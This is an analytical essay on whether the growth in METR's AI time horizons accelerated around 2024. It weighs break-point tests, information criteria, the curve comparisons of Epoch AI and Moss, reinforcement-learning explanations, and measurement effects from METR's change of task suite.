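All of these figures use January 2024 as the break date. Choosing that date because growth seemed to speed up there on the chart would tend to produce a large estimated slope change even if the true growth rate were constant. The standard errors above do not account for this.

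## Does a trend with a break fit better than a single straight line?

A trend with a break almost always fits better than a single straight line, even if growth didn't change. A trend that is allowed to bend can also stay straight, so allowing a break can't raise the squared error. The better fit is evidence of a change only if the error falls by more than it would if growth had been steady and the models had merely scattered around one line. How large a fall is convincing depends on whether someone picked the break date before or after looking at the horizons.

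### With a break date fixed in advance

The Chow test, which takes its name from the economist Gregory Chow, compares two fits. One puts a single straight line through all n models, and S₁ is the sum of the squared distances from it. The other uses separate lines for the models before and after the break date, and S₂ is the sum of the squared distances from those. The test statistic is

F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

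The numerator of F is the improvement in fit for each of the two extra parameters, an intercept and a slope for the added line. The denominator is the noise that remains after estimating four parameters. If there is no break, F is usually around 1.

If the distances from the lines are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the p-value has a simple form:

p = (S₂ / S₁)^((n − 4) / 2)

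To get p below 0.05, the break has to cut the squared error by 37% with 17 models and by 58% with 11.

With a break at January 2024, two lines fit METR's TH1 horizons significantly better than one. The comparison uses the 16 of 17 frontier models that have usable values, with those for GPT-3 (about 9 seconds) and GPT-3.5 (about 36 seconds) taken from Kwa and colleagues' estimates. Using two lines instead of one reduces the total squared error by 60%, from 4.69 to 1.89 squared doublings (F = 8.9, p ≈ 0.004). Adding the missing model, o1-preview, at any value in its possible range gives an F between 9 and 11.

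That p-value leaves out the correlated errors in the tasks and models. It also assumes that nobody used the horizons to choose January 2024.

### With a date chosen after looking at the chart

January 2024 was chosen as the break date after the data had been seen. METR first singled out 2024 in March 2025, when it saw that the newest models it had tested lay above the long-run line. It didn't use a formula to search for a break date, and the start of a calendar year is a natural place to divide the data. Still, if the line had seemed to bend in 2022 or 2023, people would now be discussing a break then instead.

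Testing the 2024 date without this problem requires later models. METR's TH1 series has six such frontier models, from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5. A line fitted to those six alone rises by 2.3 doublings a year, with a standard error of about 0.6. This estimate is between the long-run rate of 1.7 and the 3.5 that METR had reported for 2024, and is too uncertain to rule out either.

A test that uses the full series has to account for the choice of break date. With 17 models and at least three on each side of the break, there are 12 possible dates. If the 12 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. The true chance is lower because neighbouring dates divide the models almost identically, but it is still well above 5%.

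The sup-F test accounts for the search for a break date. It calculates the Chow F at every permitted date, keeps the largest value (the supremum, or "sup") and compares it with the largest values expected if there were no break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) develops the theory and explains that the ordinary F table doesn't apply because the break date exists only under the alternative hypothesis. If the trend never broke, there is no true date to estimate, and the search picks the date where the noise looks most like a break.

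Andrews therefore calculated separate critical values. They depend on how many dates the search covers, because searching more dates produces a larger maximum by chance. Researchers normally leave out the dates near both ends, where one of the lines would be based on very little data. In a correction to his table, Andrews (2003) says the common choice is to leave out 15% at each end, or about three of 17 models.

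Data with a trend need different critical values. Andrews's table is for regressions whose explanatory variables behave in much the same way throughout the sample, but METR's explanatory variable is the release date, which only increases. Information about the slope therefore comes mostly from the earliest and latest dates, which changes how the F values at different dates vary together. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function of a Dynamic Time Series* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended Andrews's test to trending data.

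He also derived different results for errors that fade quickly and errors that accumulate. When errors accumulate, a series can drift away from a straight line for a long time and appear to have a new slope. That could well happen with AI models, because successive releases share training methods.

Both authors derived their critical values for large samples, and METR has 11 to 17 unevenly spaced frontier models. With so few, simulation is the more sensible way to get a threshold:

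1. Fit a single straight line to the real horizons.
2. Create an artificial series by adding randomly drawn residuals to that line. Its trend has no break.
3. Search the artificial series for its best break date and record the largest F.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and count how often the artificial F is at least as large as the real one.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with 3,000 artificial series, though on a different measure. Its benchmark tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. For each of 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the computing time the model needed to match a given score with the time human experts needed to reach it. The trend in the ratio of these times had its clearest break in December 2025, with an F-statistic of 26.5 and a p-value below 0.001.

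Searching for the break date greatly changed the p-value for their other measure, which compares the quality of the final results and ignores computing time. The largest F was 7.2, also in December 2025. For a date fixed in advance, the formula above gives a p-value of 0.008, which most researchers would call strong evidence. The simulations, which included the search, gave a p-value of 0.12, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the single straight line.

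### What the Bayesian information criterion requires

People who have looked for a break in METR's data have mostly used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a fit by its error plus a penalty for every parameter. For a least-squares fit,

BIC = n · ln(S / n) + k · ln(n)

where S is the sum of squared errors, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of models. The fit with the lower score wins. Two extra parameters raise the penalty by 2 · ln(n), so they pay for themselves only if

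S₂ / S₁ < n^(−2/n)

For 17 models, the extra penalty is 2 × 2.83 = 5.67. Dividing by 17 gives 0.333, and e^(−0.333) is 0.72, so the break has to cut the squared error by 28%. For 11 models, the penalty is 4.80 and the required cut is 35%.

These thresholds are easier to meet than those of a significance test. For a break date fixed in advance, a 28% cut with 17 models has a Chow p-value of 0.11, and a 35% cut with 11 models has a p-value of 0.22. With 11 models and no break, two lines would therefore have the better BIC about one time in five, even if nobody had searched for the date.

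The table shows how much a break has to reduce the squared error under each rule. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is similar to the BIC but adds a fixed penalty of 2 per parameter. For a break date found by searching, the table uses a simple correction that divides the 5% threshold by the number of possible dates, which is usually stricter than necessary.

| Rule | 17 models | 11 models |
|---|---|---|
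| AIC, two extra parameters | 21% | 30% |
| BIC, two extra parameters | 28% | 35% |
| Chow test at 5%, date fixed in advance | 37% | 58% |
| Chow test at 5%, best of all dates, simple correction | 57% | 75% |

### A search for the break date on LessWrong

The most detailed public attempt to find when METR's trend changed is a LessWrong post. Its author fitted both a straight line and a line with one hinge to the logarithms of the horizons of the frontier models METR measured. The slope may change at the hinge, but the two parts of the line still meet there. A hinge adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope. The author reasoned that if the hinged line didn't fit better, the supposed change was a fluke and needed no explanation.

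The hinged line had a lower BIC than the straight line, and its faster part began around February or March 2024. The author then removed a random 20% of the models and refitted both lines, repeating this a few thousand times to see how often the hinged line still fit better. The author concluded that the hinged line clearly fits METR's data better.

A commenter who had worked on this kind of regression in the 1980s and 1990s doubted the date. In his experience the position of a hinge isn't robust, especially when the slopes on either side are similar, and he expected it to move by several months between refits. If it did, looking for a cause would be hard. The refits gave these break dates:

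| Percentile of the refits | Break date | Approximate calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | 20 February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | 23 April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | 7 May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | 11 May 2024 |

In half of the refits, the break fell within a span of about 11 weeks, so the date was more stable than the commenter had predicted. The author had already argued that an error of a month or two wouldn't matter much, because the faster trend would still have begun before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Another commenter thought, based on the chart, that the break could have come as late as mid-2024.

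The dates are less precise than they look. The later ones cluster just before 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. METR's data include no frontier model released between November 2023 and that day, and GPT-4o's horizon was low for its release date, so a fitted line tends to bend there. Many of the refits probably put the break at or next to that model. About one refit in five leaves GPT-4o out, which may explain some of the much earlier dates.

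Refits that share most of their data also resemble each other more than fresh samples would. To correct for this, statisticians who estimate a standard error by leaving out a fifth of the data at a time double the spread of the refits. Even then, the estimate is unreliable for a break date, which can jump from one model to another. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs and searched for the date again each time. Although their break was very clear, it fell on the same model in only 48% of the samples.

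Other commenters questioned the BIC. One asked whether a more flexible line always fits better, since the extra freedom could be used to match the last point exactly. The author replied that the BIC penalizes that freedom. That answers the objection as stated, but the penalty treats the break date as one more ordinary parameter. Moving the break date through several years of data gives the fit many more chances to match noise than estimating one more slope does.

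Another commenter said the penalty was arbitrary and built in a prior preference for one shape over the other. When asked for a better method, the commenter first suggested just looking at the chart, and then suggested a Bayesian calculation. It would start with odds chosen before seeing the data, say 4 to 1 in favour of the straight line, and update them by how well each shape predicts the horizons.

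That is closer to the BIC than the exchange suggests. Half the difference between two BIC scores approximates the logarithm of the factor by which the data should change the odds, so someone who starts at 4 to 1 against the hinge can require a bigger difference. The hinge then has to lower the BIC by 2.8 just to reach even odds, which raises the required cut in squared error from 28% to 39% with 17 models, and from 35% to 50% with 11. The approximation is rough with so few models, but it makes the prior explicit.

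I would put the main weakness elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that neither the BIC nor the refits give a false-alarm rate, which is how often a search would find an equally good hinge if growth had been steady throughout. A lower BIC means only that the hinged line balances error and complexity better than the straight line on these data.

Removing models at random can't show whether the bend arose by chance either, because every subset comes from the same series. Suppose the true trend was straight and GPT-4o and the two versions of GPT-4 happened to fall below it. Most subsets would still contain at least two of the three, and most would still bend in early 2024, so the hinge would keep fitting better than the straight line because of the same accident. The refits do show that the bend doesn't depend on any single model. Estimating the chance of an accident requires artificial series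 with no break, and the analysis included none.

A separate LessWrong post has the same limitation. Statistical software placed its best break at March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. Two lines had a better AIC than one, but the AIC penalizes extra parameters even less than the BIC does.

### Has anyone published a formal test?

Nobody seems to have published a test for a break in METR's horizons that accounts for the search for a break date. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons but explicitly did not challenge the exponential trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a line with a break chosen by BIC, but says that its ranking is not a formal statistical test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a break in April 2024, found by searching over dates, but in a combined capability score rather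 than in horizons.

The closest thing to an answer is a Bayesian fit by Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, posted in reply to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. That analysis found a visible kink when it included METR's older models, but it did not fit a trend with a break because the computation took too long. Korenblit fitted one, also allowing for errors in the human task times. The estimated break is in early 2024, and the slope is 0.41 before it and 3.14 after it.

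Korenblit then compared the shapes by stacking, which finds the mixture of fits that best predicts held-out data. The trend with a break got 64% of the weight. Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win", because the straight line predicted almost as well. The slope increases more than sevenfold at the break, so such a small improvement in prediction suggests that the data provide little information about the size of the change.

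The 16 TH1 models used above allow a rough version of the missing test. Two lines fit best when the break comes between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the gap that contains January 2024, so the largest F is still 8.9. Putting the break just after GPT-4o fits almost as well. Multiplying the p-value of 0.004 by the number of possible break positions, 11, gives about 0.05.

Jaffe and Sherburn's simulations suggest a similar answer. With 17 models, an F of 7.2 had a p-value of 0.12, and an F of 14.5 had a p-value of 0.003. METR's F of 8.9 is between the two but closer to the first. Their models have different release dates from METR's, so the comparison is only a guide. Still, accounting for the search for a break date weakens the evidence for a break on TH1 from strong to borderline.

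The series that joins TH1 and TH1.1 bends more sharply. For the ten of its 14 models with exact published horizons, the largest F is about 25, with the break just after GPT-4o. The same correction gives a p-value of about 0.006. But part of that bend comes from METR's remeasurement of the 2023 versions of GPT-4, which an F-test can't correct for. Both calculations also assume independent errors, so their p-values are probably too low.

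Even a clear rejection of the straight line wouldn't prove that growth changed at a particular date. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, given enough data, the sup-F test also rejects the straight line when the true trend is a smooth upward curve with no break. The test only compares one straight line with two, and two approximate such a curve better.

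## Was it a lasting change of pace, a one-off jump or a steepening curve?

People who say that horizon growth accelerated may mean any of four things. The trend may have switched to a steeper constant slope. The horizon may have jumped once and then kept growing at the old rate. It may have jumped and then grown faster than before. Or the slope may be rising continuously, with no single date when it changed.

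All four shapes can fit the same two years. Suppose the best horizon rose from 5 minutes at the start of 2024 to 320 minutes at the end of 2025, roughly what METR measured under TH1.1, and that the old rate was 1.7 doublings a year. The horizon then doubled six times, instead of the 3.4 times expected at the old rate. The table shows how each shape could account for the other 2.6 doublings and what it then predicts.

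| Shape | Source of the extra growth | Doublings a year at the end of 2025 | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | The horizon grows sixfold at once | 1.7 | 17 hours | 56 hours |
| Jump and steeper slope | The horizon grows 2.3-fold at once, and the rate rises to 2.4 | 2.4 | 28 hours | 149 hours |
| New constant slope | The rate rises to 3.0 | 3.0 | 43 hours | 341 hours |
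| Steepening curve | The rate rises by 1.3 every year | 4.3 | 165 hours | about 6 working years |

The predictions for the end of 2027 differ by a factor of more than 200. Kwa and colleagues use an example to show why the trend's slope matters so much more than its level. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, a horizon of one working month is eight doublings away, or about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

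Over a short period, a jump is easy to mistake for a steeper slope. With evenly spaced models, a jump raises the fitted growth rate by roughly

6 · p · (1 − p) · J / w

Here J is the size of the jump in doublings, w is the length of the period in years, and p is the fraction of the period before the jump. A one-off doubling in the middle of an 18-month period adds one doubling a year to the fitted rate, even though the true rate never changed. In a series of almost seven years, like METR's, the same doubling adds about 0.1 doublings a year. The slope change on TH1 is 1.1 to 1.7 doublings a year, so a single two- or threefold gain around the beginning of 2025 could produce all of it.

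### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the broadest comparison of these shapes. It fitted eight curves to earlier models and checked how well each predicted later models, using four measures of capability.

| Measure | What it contains | First forecast uses models up to | Best curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | One score per model, combined from many benchmarks | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
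| METR's horizons | TH1.1 values on a logarithmic scale | January 2024 | Separate lines |
| Combined Math Index | Results on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, mock AIME exams and MathArena | September 2024 | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 Index | Machine-learning problems with five attempts at working code and no outside tools | January 2025 | One straight line |

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One candidate used separate lines for reasoning models and all others, which allows both a jump and a change of slope. The other candidates were a single straight line, a line that could bend once, and five curves that steepen. The gentlest curve adds a logarithmic term to the line, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. No candidate was limited to a jump with an unchanged slope, but the separate lines would have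 come out parallel if that had been the best description.

Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways to test whether the result depended on the choice of models. One version kept only models that set a new record. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two converted the records into daily values so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. One of these held the best score constant until the next record, and the other drew a line between records.

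Epoch AI tested how well each curve would have forecast later results. It fitted each curve to the first few models, typically four or five, and measured its errors on the models that came later. It then added one more model to the training data and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months, but it also calculated errors for the next model alone and for three, nine and twelve months.

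With so few models, one release can determine which curve fits best. Epoch AI therefore left out each model in turn (or, for daily data, each block of 10%) and checked whether the ranking changed. It counted a curve among the best fits if it beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials.

On three of the four measures, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. But several steepening curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The evidence against a single straight line is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

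The winning curve also relies partly on hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw two lines, because no reasoning model was publicly available before September 2024. Only forecasts made after that could test the second line. Epoch AI chose to divide the models this way in 2026, when it was already well known that reasoning models had done well.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why WeirdML doesn't show the speed-up seen in the other three measures. Progress may not have sped up there because developers haven't aimed their recent training at problems with five attempts and no tools. Or the statistical test may be too weak to detect a speed-up, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress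 may not have sped up as much, or at all, on work that is harder to check.

### Moss's four trajectories

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (February 2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about the shape of the trend. Korenblit replied to this post with a fit that included a break.

Moss used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If some students sit an exam with harder questions, their marks alone don't show how able they are, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. For METR's data, the method uses the same S-shaped curve that METR fits, but replaces the logarithm of the model's horizon with the model's ability, and the logarithm of the time a human takes on the task with the task's difficulty. The steepness of the curve depends on the task, whereas in METR's fit it depends on the model.

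METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss assumed that difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of human time, but allowed each task to be easier or harder than average for its length. Moss also modeled agents' ability as a curve over time and estimated it together with task difficulty, instead of first estimating horizons and then fitting a trend to them.

Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differ a lot. The table gives the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% ranges.

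| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

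With the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), or 2.8 doublings a year. The ranges are somewhat too narrow because Moss treated the human times as exactly known, although ErnestScribbler later found that uncertainty in those times barely changes the doubling time. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it.

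None of this tests whether growth sped up in 2024. Moss's main fit used only TH1.1 results and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it tests whether the trend bends *within* the recent period. If growth had switched to a faster constant rate in early 2024, the trend would look nearly straight in those data.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that he doubted the more curved shapes would fit the early models, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly steepening power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then added the older models. The four shapes still scored about equally, but all fit poorly at the kink where the older models meet the newer ones. Moss saw little reason to go back so far. That is sensible for a forecast, but measuring the size of a speed-up also requires the growth rate before it.

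### The same shapes on METR's older suite

METR's TH1 horizons cover the whole period on one task suite, so they allow a rough comparison of the four shapes that includes the early models. The table shows least-squares fits to the horizons of the 17 frontier models, with o1-preview's set to 23 minutes, the middle of its possible range.

| Shape | Parameters estimated | Squared error, in squared doublings |
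|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 4.9 |
| One-off jump at o1-preview, same slope throughout | 3 | 3.4 |
| One-off jump at o1, same slope throughout | 3 | 2.7 |
| Steepening (quadratic) curve | 3 | 2.4 |
| New constant slope from January 2024 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | 4 | 2.1 |

The single straight line fits worst by a wide margin, and the last three shapes fit too similarly to tell which is best. A one-off jump fits poorly if it is placed at o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but is almost competitive if it is placed three months later, at o1. In that later fit, the jump doubles the horizon, and the growth rate is 1.7 doublings a year both before and after it.

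The choice is hard to make from the results for individual models. A line through the eight non-reasoning models, from GPT-2 to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also rises by 1.7 doublings a year. Compared with an extension of that line, o1's horizon was 1.4 times as long as expected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.6 times and o3's 2.3 times. The lead then stopped growing, as it would after a one-off jump, and the horizons of Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were all 1.9 to 2.3 times as long as expected. Only Claude Opus 4.5's result, at 3.4 times, suggests that the lead was still growing at the end of 2025, and its interval on TH1 is very wide.

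TH1.1 gives less support for a one-off jump. On that suite, GPT-5's horizon is 1.8 times as long as o3's, although the models came out less than four months apart. At the old growth rate, it would have been about 1.4 times as long.

### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

The most common explanation is a change in how companies train models. Until 2024, most computing power went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then put much more into reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (for example, by running tests on its code), and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. This training taught models to reason at length, and it also works on agent tasks that require many actions in a row.

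This should help especially on METR's tasks, because they are scored automatically and require long sequences of actions. Consistent with this, Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with only 2 of 32 by o1.

More evidence comes from figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 on its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artefact,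 and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. The estimated break dates fall between February and May 2024, months before o1-preview. The fast period includes GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which is a reasoning model. From GPT-4o in May to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, the horizon on TH1 rose from 9.2 to 29 minutes, or 3.7 doublings a year. If non-reasoning models were already improving that fast, reasoning can't have started the acceleration.

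But that rate depends on starting from GPT-4o, which had an unusually short horizon for its release date. If we start from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 instead, the rate up to the same Claude model is 1.8 doublings a year, almost exactly the old rate. The early models of the fast period fit the slow line about as well as the fast one. So does GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from February 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts its horizon at 30 to 40 minutes, and the line through the older non-reasoning models gives 36 minutes.

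The objection is therefore weaker than it looks, but it still has some force. The same commenter suspected that an undisclosed breakthrough, as well as more reinforcement learning, ended the lull between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI also cautions that its division between reasoning and other models isn't clean. Heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so release dates alone can't separate their effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have benefited from some of these changes without being a reasoning model.

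### Can the faster rate last?

Even if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the effect could be temporary or lasting, and Kwa and colleagues considered both possibilities. Training for agency (the ability to take many actions towards a goal) may have been a one-time boost, with companies making the easiest gains in 2024 and 2025. Growth would then slow once those gains ran out. Or such training may lengthen horizons more per unit of computing power than pretraining does, in which case growth could stay faster for as long as companies keep investing in it. Kwa and colleagues thought growth was more likely than not to stay faster than the 2019–2024 trend.

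The argument for a temporary boost is that companies can greatly increase reinforcement learning's share of training compute only once. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much reinforcement learning without buying more chips. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute, which Kwa and colleagues estimate doubles every 6 to 10 months. A commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* believed in 2025 that reinforcement learning had nearly caught up with pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. If the acceleration stopped soon, the commenter estimated, its lasting effect would be to move the old trend forward by less than a year.

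The TH1 horizons support that estimate for mid-2025. GPT-5 was about 1.2 doublings above the extended line, or 0.7 years of growth at the old rate. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 was about one year ahead of the line. On the series that combines TH1 with TH1.1, the old line is flatter and the lead is about two and a half years. A slowdown in reinforcement learning wouldn't erase this lead, so a one-off boost could still make long horizons arrive a year or more sooner.

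The budget argument applies only to the amount of computing power, though, and better methods could make each unit of reinforcement learning more productive. Models can also use more computing power while they work on a task. The argument therefore shows that one source of fast growth must weaken, but not that overall growth must slow.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned the idea of a temporary boost into an equation. In simplified form,

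horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

where each ability follows its own S-curve and eventually levels off. Because the two multiply, a new technology can take over just as the old one flattens, and the total can look like one long exponential. Fitted to METR's data, base ability passed its steepest point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, growth continues only if companies keep finding new technologies of similar importance.

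Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. That result is fragile. The fit minimizes errors in minutes, not in doublings, so the early models hardly affect it. An S-curve also levels off at twice the height of its steepest point, and the best horizons in mid-2025 were around 100 minutes, so the fit implies a ceiling near 200. Their data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes, which is above that ceiling. They say that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible.

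METR researcher David Rein favoured a new constant slope in a September 2025 interview with the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He thought the four-month doubling time, which METR had first seen in the 2024 models alone, had predicted later models much better than the seven-month one. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon on TH1, a four-month doubling time gives 142 minutes at GPT-5's release date and a seven-month one gives 95. METR measured 138 minutes for GPT-5, which supports Rein's view. He still called it a very low-confidence guess and said fitting lines with breaks to 10 or 15 points was "pretty sketchy".

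A steepening curve needs a cause that grows stronger over time, and the usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of research once horizons reached tens of hours. They added that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so if anyone ever builds one, the trend must eventually become faster than exponential. But the best horizon in 2025 was about five hours, well short of tens of hours, so AI-accelerated research is a poor explanation for a speed-up that began in 2024.

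The shape of the change may matter more for later models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (1.5 to 2.8), mostly because AI helped with research. The dispute over the shape resumed immediately. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks only the unreleased models rule that out.

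## Could the way horizons are measured have produced the speed-up?

A systematic error in METR's measurements could make the trend appear to speed up even if AI progress did not, but only if it affected models at the start and end of the fast period differently. An error that doubled every horizon would not change the growth rate. An error that inflated all growth rates by the same factor would raise the rates before and after 2024 proportionally, so it couldn't explain why the later rate is more than twice the earlier one.

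The error would also have to be large. If it grew steadily from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it would have to reach a factor of about 17 to account for the whole slope change on the combined series (2.7 doublings a year). On TH1 alone, where the slope change is 1.1 to 1.7 doublings a year, it would have to reach a factor of three to six.

Most real errors affect only a few models, and their effect on the slope depends on how far those models' release dates are from the average. In a line fitted to the nine TH1.1 models released since 2024, doubling the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 adds 0.42 doublings a year to the growth rate. Doubling GPT-5's horizon adds 0.28, and doubling o3's adds 0.13. Doubling GPT-4o's horizon subtracts 0.32, because it raises the start of the line.

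### The change of task suite

When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026, its estimates fell for models with horizons of a few minutes and rose for models with horizons of about an hour or more. The table shows the changes METR published and how each one affects the growth rate since 2024, in doublings a year.

| Model | Change from TH1 to TH1.1 | Change in doublings | Effect on the growth rate since 2024 |
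|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −35% | −0.6 | not in the fit |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | −57% | −1.2 | not in the fit |
| GPT-4o | −46% | −0.9 | +0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | +0.1 | +0.01 |
| o3 | +29% | +0.4 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5 | +55% | +0.6 | +0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | +0.1 | +0.06 |

Together the revisions add almost 0.6 doublings a year to the growth rate since 2024, and half of that comes from GPT-4o. METR's own estimate of the doubling time fell from 109 days before the change to 89 after it, which is an increase of about 0.8 doublings a year. The difference presumably comes from the three models that METR left out of the new fit and from the models whose revised values its announcement doesn't list.

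METR changed its tasks and the software for running them at the same time, so either change could have caused the pattern. For three models, METR tried all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. The horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
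| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With either version of the software, the new tasks lower GPT-4o's measured horizon, leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about the same and raise o3's, so the steeper slope comes from the tasks. The new software also lowered GPT-4o's horizon, but by only a minute on the new tasks, which adds less than 0.1 doublings a year to the slope.

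METR added HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the 2025 paper, and revised or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. It didn't set out to make the suite harder for weak models and easier for strong ones, but it had no strict rule for which tasks belong in the suite, so the mix of difficulty could shift. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite. If that's right, the lower values for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are closer to the truth, and TH1 understated the speed-up.

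The growth rate *before* 2024 fell from 1.7 to 1.4 doublings a year for a less defensible reason. METR re-measured GPT-4 but not GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Running those three again would have required major changes to the program that lets them use tools. If re-measuring had cut GPT-2's horizon by 57%, as it did for the November 2023 GPT-4, the earlier rate would return to 1.7 and the slope change would shrink from 2.7 to 2.4.

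GPT-2 probably wouldn't have fallen that far, though. Its two-second horizon depends mainly on the single-step SWAA tasks, and TH1.1 still has 66 of them. All the tasks METR added come from HCAST, which has nothing much shorter than a minute. GPT-3.5's 36-second horizon is closer to the affected range.

None of this could have created the speed-up. METR had already seen it in March 2025, ten months before TH1.1 existed, and two lines fit the TH1 horizons better than one. The new suite made a moderate speed-up look like a sharp one.

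### Too few long tasks

From February to November 2025, the best measured horizon rose from about one hour to almost five. TH1 had very few tasks in that range. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong user shash42 counted 14 tasks of one to four hours and argued that people were basing investment decisions and research priorities on them.

METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at just under one hour, although the model's success on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours suggests a horizon close to two hours. The estimate was lower because the model failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole logistic curve down. That band had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model to hack. If so, a gap in one subject cut its measured horizon roughly in half.

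This error hardly affects the slope, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out near the middle of the period. The same error for Claude Opus 4.5 would affect the slope much more.

A commenter on the post pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the whole suite and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long. Five percentage points of 170 tasks is eight or nine tasks, so each additional task solved lengthens the horizon by about 9%, though this is a rough estimate because METR gives tasks different weights. Two lucky successes by Claude Opus 4.5 would raise the measured growth rate since 2024 by about 0.1 doublings a year.

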